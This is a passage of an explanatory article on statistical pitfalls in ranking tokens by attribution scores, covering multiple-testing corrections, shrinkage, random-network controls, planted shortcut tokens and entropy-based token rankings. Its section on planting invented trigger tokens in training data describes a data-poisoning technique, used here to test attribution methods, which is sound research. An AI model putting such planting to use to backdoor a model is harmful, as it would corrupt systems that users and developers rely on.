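| Position | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
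|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Six tokens are significant without a correction, two with Bonferroni and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. The third token is included in the five even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its own threshold, because the fifth token's p-value is below its threshold.

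Benjamini-Hochberg also needs fewer permutations. If 200 of 20,000 tokens pass, the threshold at position 200 is 0.0005, which about 2,000 permutations can reach. But it allows more errors, and up to about 10 of those 200 findings may be false. That limit applies to the whole set, so the share of false findings could be much higher among the ten most surprising tokens that a researcher chooses to quote.

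Clustering and multiple testing are known problems. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and lists violated independence assumptions and uncorrected multiple comparisons among recurring concerns.

### A test for words that give away the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) applied a Bonferroni correction across a whole vocabulary, though they were testing datasets, not attribution scores. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the answer, because even "amazing" can appear in a negative review. They call a word that does predict it an artifact.

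One of their datasets was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three labels. The first sentence may imply the second (entailment), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). If a word gives nothing away, each label should accompany it about a third of the time. The test measures how far the data depart from this:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is 1/3. With a significance threshold of 0.01 and a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words, z has to reach about 5 for a word to count as significant.

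A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has a z of only 2.4 and fails the test. A word that occurs 30,000 times, 36 per cent of them in neutral pairs, has a z of 9.8 and passes easily. A ranking by p̂ alone would put the word seen three times at the top. Earlier studies had this problem with pointwise mutual information, which gives the same order as p̂ when the labels are balanced, and they dealt with it by adding arbitrary minimum counts.

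In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to". Slight biases in such common words seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word had a high z for that label than when it had a low z.

But z combines the strength of a link with the amount of data, so it is a poor measure of strength alone. Even a word that always occurs with the same label must occur about 13 times to pass. The test also counts two appearances of a word in one sentence pair as two observations, although the pair has only one label.

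The number of words that pass also depends on the size of the dataset. *CKBP v2* (2023) applied the same test to a dataset of commonsense statements, leaving out words with fewer than 20 occurrences, and flagged 83 of 3,852 words. The paper concludes that the dataset has relatively few artifacts. That may be right, but with less data fewer words would pass even if the bias were the same, so we can't compare this share with SNLI's.

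### Shrinking the averages

A test shows whether a token's true mean probably differs from zero. To estimate how large it is, a researcher can use shrinkage, which pulls each average towards the mean of all tokens:

shrunken average = μ + w(ā − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

In this formula, ā is the token's average, μ is the mean of all tokens, s is the spread of the token's scores, and τ (the prior spread) is how much true means vary between tokens. The weight w is close to 1 for tokens with a lot of data and close to 0 for tokens with little.

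With μ = 0, s = 1 and τ = 0.1, the leading noise tokens from the earlier example compare with its one real token like this:

| Token | Occurrences | Average | Weight | Shrunken average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 3.85 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 100 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Real | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The real token now ranks first. With these values, w equals n/(n + 100), so shrinkage has the same effect as giving every token 100 extra occurrences with average scores. For clustered data, n should be the effective sample size. The token with 200 occurrences in 20 documents would then get a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.67.

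The researcher can estimate τ from the corpus. Suppose the average attributions of tokens seen 100 times have a variance of 0.02. Noise contributes s²/n = 1/100 = 0.01, so the remaining 0.01 is τ². If the averages differed only because of noise, the estimate of τ would be near zero, and every token would shrink to about the same value, leaving no ranking to report.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) developed a version for word counts. Its main example compares the words that Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. Ranking words by the difference between the parties' word shares put common words such as "to" and "the" at the top. Ranking them by the ratio of the odds filled the list with obscure word stems such as "bankruptci".

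Their solution adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both parties' speeches, in proportion to how common the word is in Senate speeches on all topics. If the word occurs y times among a party's N words, and the prior adds α occurrences of it and A words in total, then

δ = ln[(y_D + α)/(N_D + A − y_D − α)] − ln[(y_R + α)/(N_R + A − y_R − α)]

where D and R are the two parties. Dividing δ by its standard error, which is roughly √(1/(y_D + α) + 1/(y_R + α)), gives a z-score for ranking the words.

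Suppose each party speaks 100,000 words and the prior adds 10,000 to each. If Democrats use a word five times and Republicans never use it, its raw odds ratio is infinite. With one imaginary occurrence added on each side, δ is 1.79, the standard error is 1.08, and z is 1.7. If Democrats say "women" 600 times and Republicans say it 300 times, with five imaginary occurrences added on each side, δ is 0.69, but the standard error is only 0.07, so z is 9.8 and "women" ranks far higher.

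Monroe and colleagues first tried z-scores with a very weak prior, but words such as "the", "of" and "be" still ranked high for Republicans. The stronger prior replaced them with stems including "infant", "brutal" and "aliv". The second list makes more sense, which is only weak evidence that the ranking is better, because a misleading list can make sense too. Speeches about sports are a more convincing test, because the parties have little reason to differ there. A related method, whose prior sets small differences to exactly zero, found only a handful of partisan words in those speeches, all with very small differences.

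To use this method on attribution scores, a researcher can compare high-scoring occurrences with all other occurrences instead of comparing two parties. The result is close to the logarithm of a token's enrichment, with a correction for small counts. The standard error is still calculated as if every word were independent, so a senator who repeats a slogan throughout one speech could move that slogan up the list. Resampling whole speeches would give a better standard error.

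### Every ranking favours some tokens

Shrinkage improves the estimate for each token, but a list of the highest shrunken averages is biased towards common tokens. Gelman and Price (1999) explain why for disease maps in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*. They simulated kidney cancer death rates in US counties, making the true rates unrelated to population, and highlighted the tenth of counties with the highest estimates. Counties averaged 80,000 people overall, but the highlighted ones averaged 16,000 with raw rates and 190,000 with shrunken rates.

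Raw rates vary most in small counties, so small counties have most of the extreme values. Shrinkage pulls their rates towards the national average, so even a small county whose true rate is high rarely reaches the top of the ranking. A significance test doesn't solve the problem either, because a large county can pass it with a rate only slightly above that average.

Tokens behave the same way. Suppose true means have a spread of 0.1 at every frequency and the scores have a spread of 1. Then 2.3 per cent of tokens have a true mean above 0.2. The table gives the share of tokens that would pass each of three possible cut-offs.

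| Occurrences | True mean above 0.2 | Raw average above 0.2 | Shrunken average above 0.2 | z above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 42% | almost 0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 7.9% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 38% |

These methods can therefore miss a rare token with a decisive effect. For example, a token from a trigger phrase might occur three times, with an average score of 2. Its shrunken average would be 0.06, lower than those of thousands of unremarkable common tokens. Its z-score would be 3.5, giving a p-value of about 0.0003, which is too high to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 tokens.

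Gelman and Price found a score that gives large and small counties an equal chance of selection. For tokens, it would be (ā − μ)/√(τ² + s²/n). This score doesn't estimate anything a reader wants to know. Also, because most tokens are rare, most of the selected tokens would be rare, and their true means would be lower on average than those of the selected common tokens.

They were more hopeful about showing the uncertainty directly. Their method draws a plausible true value for every county, maps the highest ones, and repeats this several times so that readers can look for patterns that persist. They thought such maps would confuse most audiences. For a token list, though, one extra column can give the percentage of draws in which each token made the top 20. The noise token with a single score of 3.85 would have about a 5 per cent chance of a true mean above 0.2, compared with 2.3 per cent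 for a token with no data.

Researchers can also collect more occurrences of a token, which they can't do with a county's residents. If they find or write 30 more texts containing the rare trigger, and its average stays at 2, its z-score rises to about 11 and its shrunken average to 0.5. So it seems best to keep a separate list of rare tokens with high raw averages as candidates for more data.

### Is the top token really first?

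A token's score can be far above zero even when its rank is uncertain. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests for the ranks themselves. These tests apply to many kinds of importance score, including averages of scores for individual inputs.

To verify the top feature, the procedure compares it with every lower one and requires all the comparisons to be significant. The calculation accounts for the feature having been chosen because it came first. If the top feature passes, the procedure tests the second against every feature below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. The data support the ranking down to the last feature that passed. A separate test checks whether the top K features are the right set, in any order.

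Suppose the three highest averages are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.31, each with a standard error of 0.05. For the top two, the test gives the same result as an ordinary two-sided comparison. The gap of 0.04 is 0.57 times its standard error of 0.07, so the p-value is 0.57 and we can't say which token is first. But the test for the set gives a p-value of 0.01, so we can say with some confidence that these are the top two tokens, and a paper could report them as tied.

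Rare tokens make ranks much harder to verify. A test can't show that a token averaging 0.3 over 10,000 occurrences ranks above one that scored 0.29 in its only appearance, because the rare token's true mean could easily be 1. The tests also assume roughly bell-shaped errors and known standard errors, and a single occurrence gives no basis for either assumption. A researcher therefore has to restrict the claim to tokens above some minimum count and state that restriction.

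Goldwasser and Hooker warn against collecting data until a ranking becomes significant. Each time the data are tested again, there is another chance of a false positive, so an ordinary test's error rate rises above its stated level. Their sampling methods correct for this, but fixing the number of documents in advance is simpler.

### Confirming the list on new documents

Using held-out data avoids much of this difficulty. The researcher splits the documents into two parts, makes the top-20 list from one, and tests only those 20 tokens on the other. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which a test can reach with 399 permutations instead of the about 400,000 needed for the full vocabulary. The averages in the second part are also free of the winner's curse.

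The split should keep related documents together. If two chapters of one novel end up on different sides, the ranking of a character's name will seem to replicate. Even then, half the data may be too little for uncommon tokens, and some tokens on the list may not appear in the second part at all.

A held-out part of the same corpus can confirm a result only for similar text. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows why this matters, using models that process gene activity, in which tokens stand for genes. Kendiukhov tested whether attention weights could predict which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene. In a layer Kendiukhov had chosen beforehand using separate data, attention scored an AUROC of 0.704 and simple correlations between genes scored 0.703, where 0.5 is chance and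 1 is perfect.

Kendiukhov then looked for the best of the model's 18 layers, using cross-validation and a Bonferroni correction. That layer scored 0.743, significantly better than correlation. But in a second dataset, where researchers had activated genes instead of suppressing them, attention did worse than correlation. In a different type of cell, it did better. The best layer's advantage may well have been real in the first dataset, but it didn't hold for the model in general.

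### What if almost everything is significant?

Kilgarriff's *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (2005) argues that significance tests are the wrong tool for large corpora. People don't choose words at random, so a null hypothesis of no relationship is never exactly true, and with enough data a test will reject it. For example, with data on a billion shopping trips, we could probably detect a relationship between buying cat food and buying shoe polish, even though the two have no obvious connection.

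Kilgarriff randomly split 820 British texts into two halves and compared word frequencies between them. If words were random draws, a measure of the difference would average 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group.

I think this experiment is better evidence against word-based tests than against significance testing in general. Lijffijt and colleagues randomly split texts into groups that were very similar to each other, and the tests that compared whole texts gave sound p-values for reasonably common, evenly spread words. But Kilgarriff's broader argument still holds, because two groups of texts that differ in some real way will nearly always differ slightly in most of their words. For example, a token with a true mean of 0.005 and 10 million independent occurrences would be about 16 standard errors from zero, although its effect is a sixtieth of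 0.3.

Linguists have drawn different conclusions from this. Koplenig sides with Kilgarriff in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (2019), but proposes a new test in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* (2019), because researchers still need some way to judge whether a difference is substantial. Gries replied to Kilgarriff that researchers should also report effect sizes and confidence intervals. In the mailing-list post *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation* (2010), Gries added that p-values corrected for multiple testing sometimes do exactly what they should. The post was a reply to someone who had suggested ignoring any difference in frequency smaller than a factor of two.

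Effect sizes don't show which words matter either. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, a response to Gardner and colleagues, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label even when changing the word wouldn't change the label. A word that does affect the label can also be uncorrelated with it. Eisenstein concludes that nearly all words will correlate with labels to some extent, and that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject.

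Still, a researcher can build a minimum effect into the test. They can decide in advance that effects below 0.1 don't matter, then test whether a token's true mean is above 0.1 rather than above zero. The token with a mean of 0.005 then fails no matter how much data there is. The token with an average of 0.3 over 10,000 independent occurrences passes, because its average is 20 standard errors above the minimum. The researcher has to justify the choice of 0.1 in terms of the model's output, such as the smallest change in log-probability that would alter its answers.

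## Do the scores reflect what the model has learned and used?

A token's average attribution can pass every significance test without reflecting anything the model has learned. For example, a scoring method might give punctuation high scores in any network, trained or not.

Researchers can check whether the scores reflect what the model has learned and used by repeating the analysis on an untrained network, using texts in which they know which tokens matter, and comparing several attribution methods.

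### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in the usual way. Activity in some spots in the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for multiple comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models needs the same kind of control. The researchers used a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the network couldn't have learned anything about sentiment. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activity over each sentence. Some of the main patterns in that activity correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity,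 also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

These two results involve different errors. The correlations are an estimation error that, according to the paper, a correction for multiple testing should remove. The probe's accuracy may be real, because even a random network turns "great" and "awful" into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with which label. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment, since the probe measures only what someone can read from the network's activity. More data would make the accuracy more certain but wouldn't strengthen that conclusion.

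Token rankings, too, can measure something other than what a paper makes claims about. Even perfectly precise scores for Pu and colleagues' refusal triggers would describe their classifiers, not the chatbots.

### Testing against random networks

To test a claim, a researcher chooses a statistic that measures support for it and calculates that statistic for the real network and for B randomised copies. If b of the copies do at least as well as the real network, then

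p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

This is the permutation-test formula with random networks instead of random signs, so 20 copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the correlation between the scores and the effects of actual interventions as the statistic.

There are several ways to build the comparison, and each tests a different explanation.

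| Comparison | What a better result from the real network suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training produced the result |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above them | The result was not already present in the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | The result depends on that block |
| Internal activity randomly rotated | The result depends on the particular directions the network uses |
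| Partly trained network | Later training contributed |
| Labels shuffled | The result depends on the real link between texts and labels |

The choice of baseline can greatly change the conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and still explained about 38 per cent after passing through random layers. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, but someone who compared them only with random guessing would have credited them with much that was already in the embeddings.

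Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. This doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the test used only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

### What would a random network put on the list?

Suppose a researcher ranks 5,000 tokens and keeps the top 50. Two unrelated top-50 lists share 50 × 50/5,000 = 0.5 tokens on average, and they share three or more only about 1.4 per cent of the time. If the lists from two trained models share 12 tokens, the overlap is far more than chance would produce, but it doesn't by itself show that both models learned the same thing.

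Suppose the scoring method favours common tokens so strongly that only the 200 most common can reach the top 50. Two otherwise unrelated lists will then share 50 × 50/200 = 12.5 tokens on average, so an overlap of 12 is no evidence of shared learning. A randomised network is a fairer baseline because its list shows what the corpus, tokenizer and scoring method produce without training.

The researcher should rerun the analysis on at least 20 randomised copies of the model, with the same texts, minimum count and rule for joining word pieces. A random network's own predictions are arbitrary, so the scores should be for the same output in every network, such as the correct label. The published list can then show each token's typical rank in the random networks beside its rank in the trained one. If a token ranks third in the trained model and about fifth in most random ones, training isn't needed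 to explain its position.

The claim also needs a test. To test the claim that sentiment words dominate the list, one could count the sentiment words in the top 50. If the real list has 18 and none of 20 random lists has more than 7, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. But if the random lists usually have 15 to 20, the real list is no evidence that the model learned to use sentiment words.

Full randomisation is a poor comparison for some scores. Masud and Parvez's scores measure the effect of fine-tuning on bad medical advice, so a more useful comparison would be the same model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on sound medical advice. If assurance words gained just as much in that model, their scores would not be explained by the advice being bad.

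### Do published methods pass?

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a version of this check on four datasets and four language models. They compared a trained classifier with one trained from a different random start, and with an untrained one. For each text, they selected the quarter of the tokens with the highest scores under each classifier. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either.

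| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections would overlap by about 14 per cent. For the first three methods, the trained classifier's selection was about as similar to the untrained classifier's as to a second trained classifier's. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the untrained classifier from the trained ones.

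But the test probably makes the gradient methods look worse than they are. The untrained classifier had random weights only in its top layers. It kept the trained classifier's encoder, which does most of the processing, so the two shared most of their weights. The second trained classifier may have shared fewer weights with the first. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which runs a similar test on image models, also warns that scores can stay similar after randomisation because some of the input's structure survives.

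Other methods do better. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) repeated the test with its own method and found overlaps of 41 to 56 per cent between trained classifiers, but only 12 to 28 per cent between trained and untrained ones.

### Clear explanations of untrained networks

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal activity into thousands of components called latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. They usually identify the concept by reading the texts and tokens that activate the latent most, so the evidence closely resembles a top-k list with examples.

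This reading can be automated. A language model writes an explanation of a latent from its top examples, and a test measures how well a model can use that explanation to tell which tokens activate the latent. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to randomised versions of them. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

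The results for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped. One latent in an untrained network scored 0.971 with the explanation that it responds to "old" as a sign of age. But its top examples include the "old" in the surname "Bartholdy" as well as "44-year-old", so the latent responds to the token, and the link to age comes from the explanation.

Random networks can produce such latents because they give every "old" the same starting embedding. When Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with fresh random numbers at every occurrence, the scores fell to about chance. A different measure, the variety of tokens a latent responds to, did separate trained from random networks. Latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, while those in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. A latent that responds to "growth", "progress"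 and "development" is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds only to "old".

Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In one, automated scores distinguished the two when the networks had a single layer, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. In another, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because a rare word often already corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful chess idea, such as a fork, need not be rare. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find anything extra in trained language models.

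In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. So a readable explanation also doesn't show that the autoencoder has learned the model's own concepts.

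### Planting a known answer

Besides testing a method on a random network, where there is nothing to find, it's important to check that it finds something known to be there. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts in training data for text classifiers. They enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent with copies of existing texts, inserted an invented token, "#0" or "#1", into each copy, and set the copy's label to the matching 0 or 1.

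They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcut by testing them on new texts containing the tokens. Classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, no better than chance. A good attribution method should therefore give the planted token the highest score. The table shows how often each method did so for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in sequence.

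| Method | LSTM, film reviews | BERT, film reviews | LSTM, toxic comments | BERT, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 95% | 99% | 37% | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 29% | 100% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100% | 29% | 100% | 41% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

A method that works on one network can fail on another, and small choices in its setup also matter. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients raised its success on the film reviews from 29 to 71 per cent. Gradient times input always found the shortcut in the LSTM when it was a single planted token, but the method's precision fell as low as 35 per cent when the label depended on two tokens together.

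These were classifiers with artificially clean shortcuts, and each result came from one training run, so the table is a poor guide to which method to use on a modern chatbot. The procedure is more useful than the scores, because researchers can plant tokens in their own training data and see whether they reach the top of the final ranking. Planting one token 10 times, another 100 times and a third 1,000 times would also show how common a token must be to rank near the top. If only the third reaches the top 50, a rare token's absence from the list is weak evidence that it has little effect.

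### A needle in a long text

Planting shortcuts requires training a model, which may be too expensive. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead hid a sentence in a long prompt. The sentence gives "Yin" as the password to the invented "zone of Hagazin", and the prompt ends by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every token for its contribution to the answer "Yin". They counted the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question as relevant, and the thousands of tokens of essay text around the sentence as irrelevant.

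The table shows the share of the total score that went to relevant text in Mistral 7B. It covers four of the six existing methods and the paper's own method, which adjusts the model's attention to find the tokens that raise the answer's probability. AT2 is Cohen-Wang and colleagues' attention-based method.

| Method | 1,000-token prompt | 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
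| Size of the gradient | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 45.3% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods gave more than 94 per cent of the score to irrelevant text, which made up more than 99 per cent of the prompt. Irrelevant text can receive that much of the score even when a method favours relevant tokens. With AT2, the 72 or so relevant tokens averaged 0.078 per cent of the score each, about eight times the average of 0.0095 per cent for irrelevant tokens. With gradient size, the ratio was only 1.6.

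A ranking by total score is distorted most. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the irrelevant text and gets only the average irrelevant score, its 500 or so occurrences receive 4.7 per cent of the total, almost as much as all the relevant tokens together. Its share may be higher in practice, since in an example that Zhang and colleagues show, much of AT2's misplaced score falls on common function words and punctuation. Adding more prompts won't average this out, because the same kinds of token get the extra score each time.

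Ranking by average helps, but it can nearly hide a token's important uses, because most words are relevant in some places and irrelevant in others. Suppose "password" matters in one of its ten occurrences and gets the typical AT2 scores for a 10,000-token prompt. Its average is then 0.016 per cent, only 1.7 times that of a token that never matters.

Texts of different lengths cause another problem if the scores in each text add up to the same total, as they do in this test. Irrelevant tokens in the 1,000-token prompt average 0.086 per cent with AT2, more than relevant tokens in the 10,000-token prompt. A ranking that combined the two would favour words from short texts. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens in its text makes the average score 1 in every text. Relevant tokens in the long prompt then average 7.8, and irrelevant tokens in the short one average 0.9. A researcher can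 also rank long and short texts separately.

The test has limits. Zhang and colleagues assume that the essay text has no influence on the answer, but it could slightly affect the model's confidence in "Yin". The task is also simple retrieval, where the relevant text is unusually easy to define. A method that gives most of its total score to the wrong tokens may still rank tokens usefully. In a separate question-answering test, removing the 90 per cent of tokens with the lowest AT2 scores left a Qwen model with 56 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.6 per cent when the tokens had equal scores.

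### When methods agree or disagree

Attribution methods often disagree about the same text. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the size of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and an intermediate one from integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median correlations between rankings were below 0.5.

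Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In Sundararajan and colleagues' flat-topped example, the gradient gives x no credit because a small change in x doesn't affect the output, while resetting x to zero does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking first that the methods explain the same output, use the same units of text and compare the input with the same alternatives. Methods can also spread their scores very differently, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes, so it is safer to compare how they rank tokens than how many tokens pass a fixed threshold.

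Agreement between methods can also mislead. On BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had identical precision in all nine of Bastings and colleagues' tests, between 29 and 59 per cent. A researcher who ran both might have taken their agreement as a reason to trust a list that often missed the planted tokens. Agreement between a gradient method and a deletion method is stronger evidence, because they are less likely to share an error.

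Random networks provide a baseline here too. Suppose two methods' top-50 lists share 30 tokens on the trained model. If they share 27 on a randomised copy, most of the agreement probably comes from the corpus or from a bias the methods share. If they share only 4, the agreement depends on what the model learned.

Taking a majority vote among attribution methods is risky, because some may contribute only noise. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, had another model rewrite the highest-scoring words in a text until a fine-tuned Gemma model changed its answer. On short film reviews, this meant rewriting about 34 per cent of the tokens when they were ranked by gradient size, but 45 per cent with integrated gradients, KernelSHAP or a random order. Two methods that did no better than random could therefore have outvoted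 the useful one. On news articles, every method was within about two percentage points of random. The test may understate how well integrated gradients works, because it used only five steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

Repeating one method is a narrower check. *XU-RS* (2026) requires an average overlap of at least 75 per cent among the top 20 tokens when it repeats its calculations, but states that this doesn't test whether the scores explain meaningful evidence. This check can show that a ranking is stable for one model, but another model might rank the tokens differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, by adding small random changes to its attention weights. The variants' token rankings for the same sentences had an average correlation of only 0.64. Though small, the changes were much larger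 than those from typical fine-tuning, so real retrained models may agree more closely.

According to the paper, the scores are unstable because neighbouring words, such as "very" and "good", carry overlapping information. "Very" may score higher in one model and "good" in another, even if both models rely on the phrase. Scoring "very good" as a single unit would give a more stable result than scoring each word separately.

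## Does changing the top-ranked tokens change the model's behaviour?

If a model relies on a token, changing that token should change the model's behaviour. This is the most direct test of a ranking, but it needs its own control, because changing any common word is likely to affect the model's behaviour slightly.

Studies disagree about the effect of removing "wait", "hmm" and similar words, which shows how much the result depends on the control. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, use these words constantly, often just before checking a step or trying another approach. Several studies rank them among the most important tokens in the working. One study found that models do much worse without them, while two others found that models do about as well and write less.

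### Scores that aren't attributions

Two of the rankings in this dispute use entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain, 0.69 if two are equally likely and 2.30 if ten are equally likely. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In this case, the first is the model's internal state at one step and the second is the correct answer.

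Both are importance scores, but they aren't attributions because they don't measure how much a token contributed to an output. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so "Wait" and "So" would get the same score at the same position. Researchers still average or count these scores by token and report the top-ranked tokens, so noise, frequency and missing controls cause the same problems as before.

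### Positions where the model is uncertain

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen3-8B answer the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. They recorded the entropy at more than a million tokens. About half the values were below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss.

The researchers then averaged entropy by token, keeping only tokens that occurred more than 100 times, and drew word clouds of the 100 highest and 100 lowest. The highest included connectives such as "wait", "however", "unless" and "because", along with "suppose" and "assume". The lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. They call the high-entropy tokens "forks", where the reasoning can take different paths.

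The cut-off of 100 removes the worst of the noise, but the contrast may reflect language in general more than reasoning. In any kind of text, the ending of a long word is nearly certain once a model has written the first half, while the start of a clause is usually hard to predict. Making the same list from news articles would show how much of the pattern is specific to mathematics. The researchers also compared Qwen3-14B before and after reasoning training on the same text, and 87 per cent of the most uncertain fifth of positions were the same, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that reasoning training didn't produce the pattern.

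Another experiment varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities. Lowering it only at positions where entropy exceeded 0.672 hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at those uncertain positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense.

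Much of this follows from what entropy means. Suppose the model has two possible tokens:

| Position | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 99.99% and 0.01% | 99% and 1% | 91% and 9% |
| Uncertain | 69% and 31% | 60% and 40% | 55% and 45% |

Lowering the temperature barely affects a choice that is already nearly certain, so it can do little harm there. Raising it makes an error that had a 1 per cent chance nine times as likely, and four times as many positions fall below the threshold as above it. We would expect a similar result whatever words appeared at the uncertain positions.

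The main experiment used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The researchers trained one set of models on all positions and another on only the 20 per cent with the highest entropy. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average, all positions | Average, top 20% | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
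| 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | +37% |
| 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | +61% |
| 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 7.7 | 11.0 | +24% |

The gain grew with model size. Longer answers alone don't explain it, because the 32B model's scores rose most although the 14B model's answers lengthened most. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so even an 11-point gain is just over three problems, and another training run might give a different figure.

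Other runs used the top 10 per cent, the top 50 per cent and the bottom 80 per cent of positions. Training the 8B model on the bottom 80 per cent gave much worse results, so the choice of positions matters. That is to be expected, though, because likely tokens have small gradients. A run on a random 20 per cent would help show how much of the gain comes from choosing uncertain positions and how much from training on fewer tokens.

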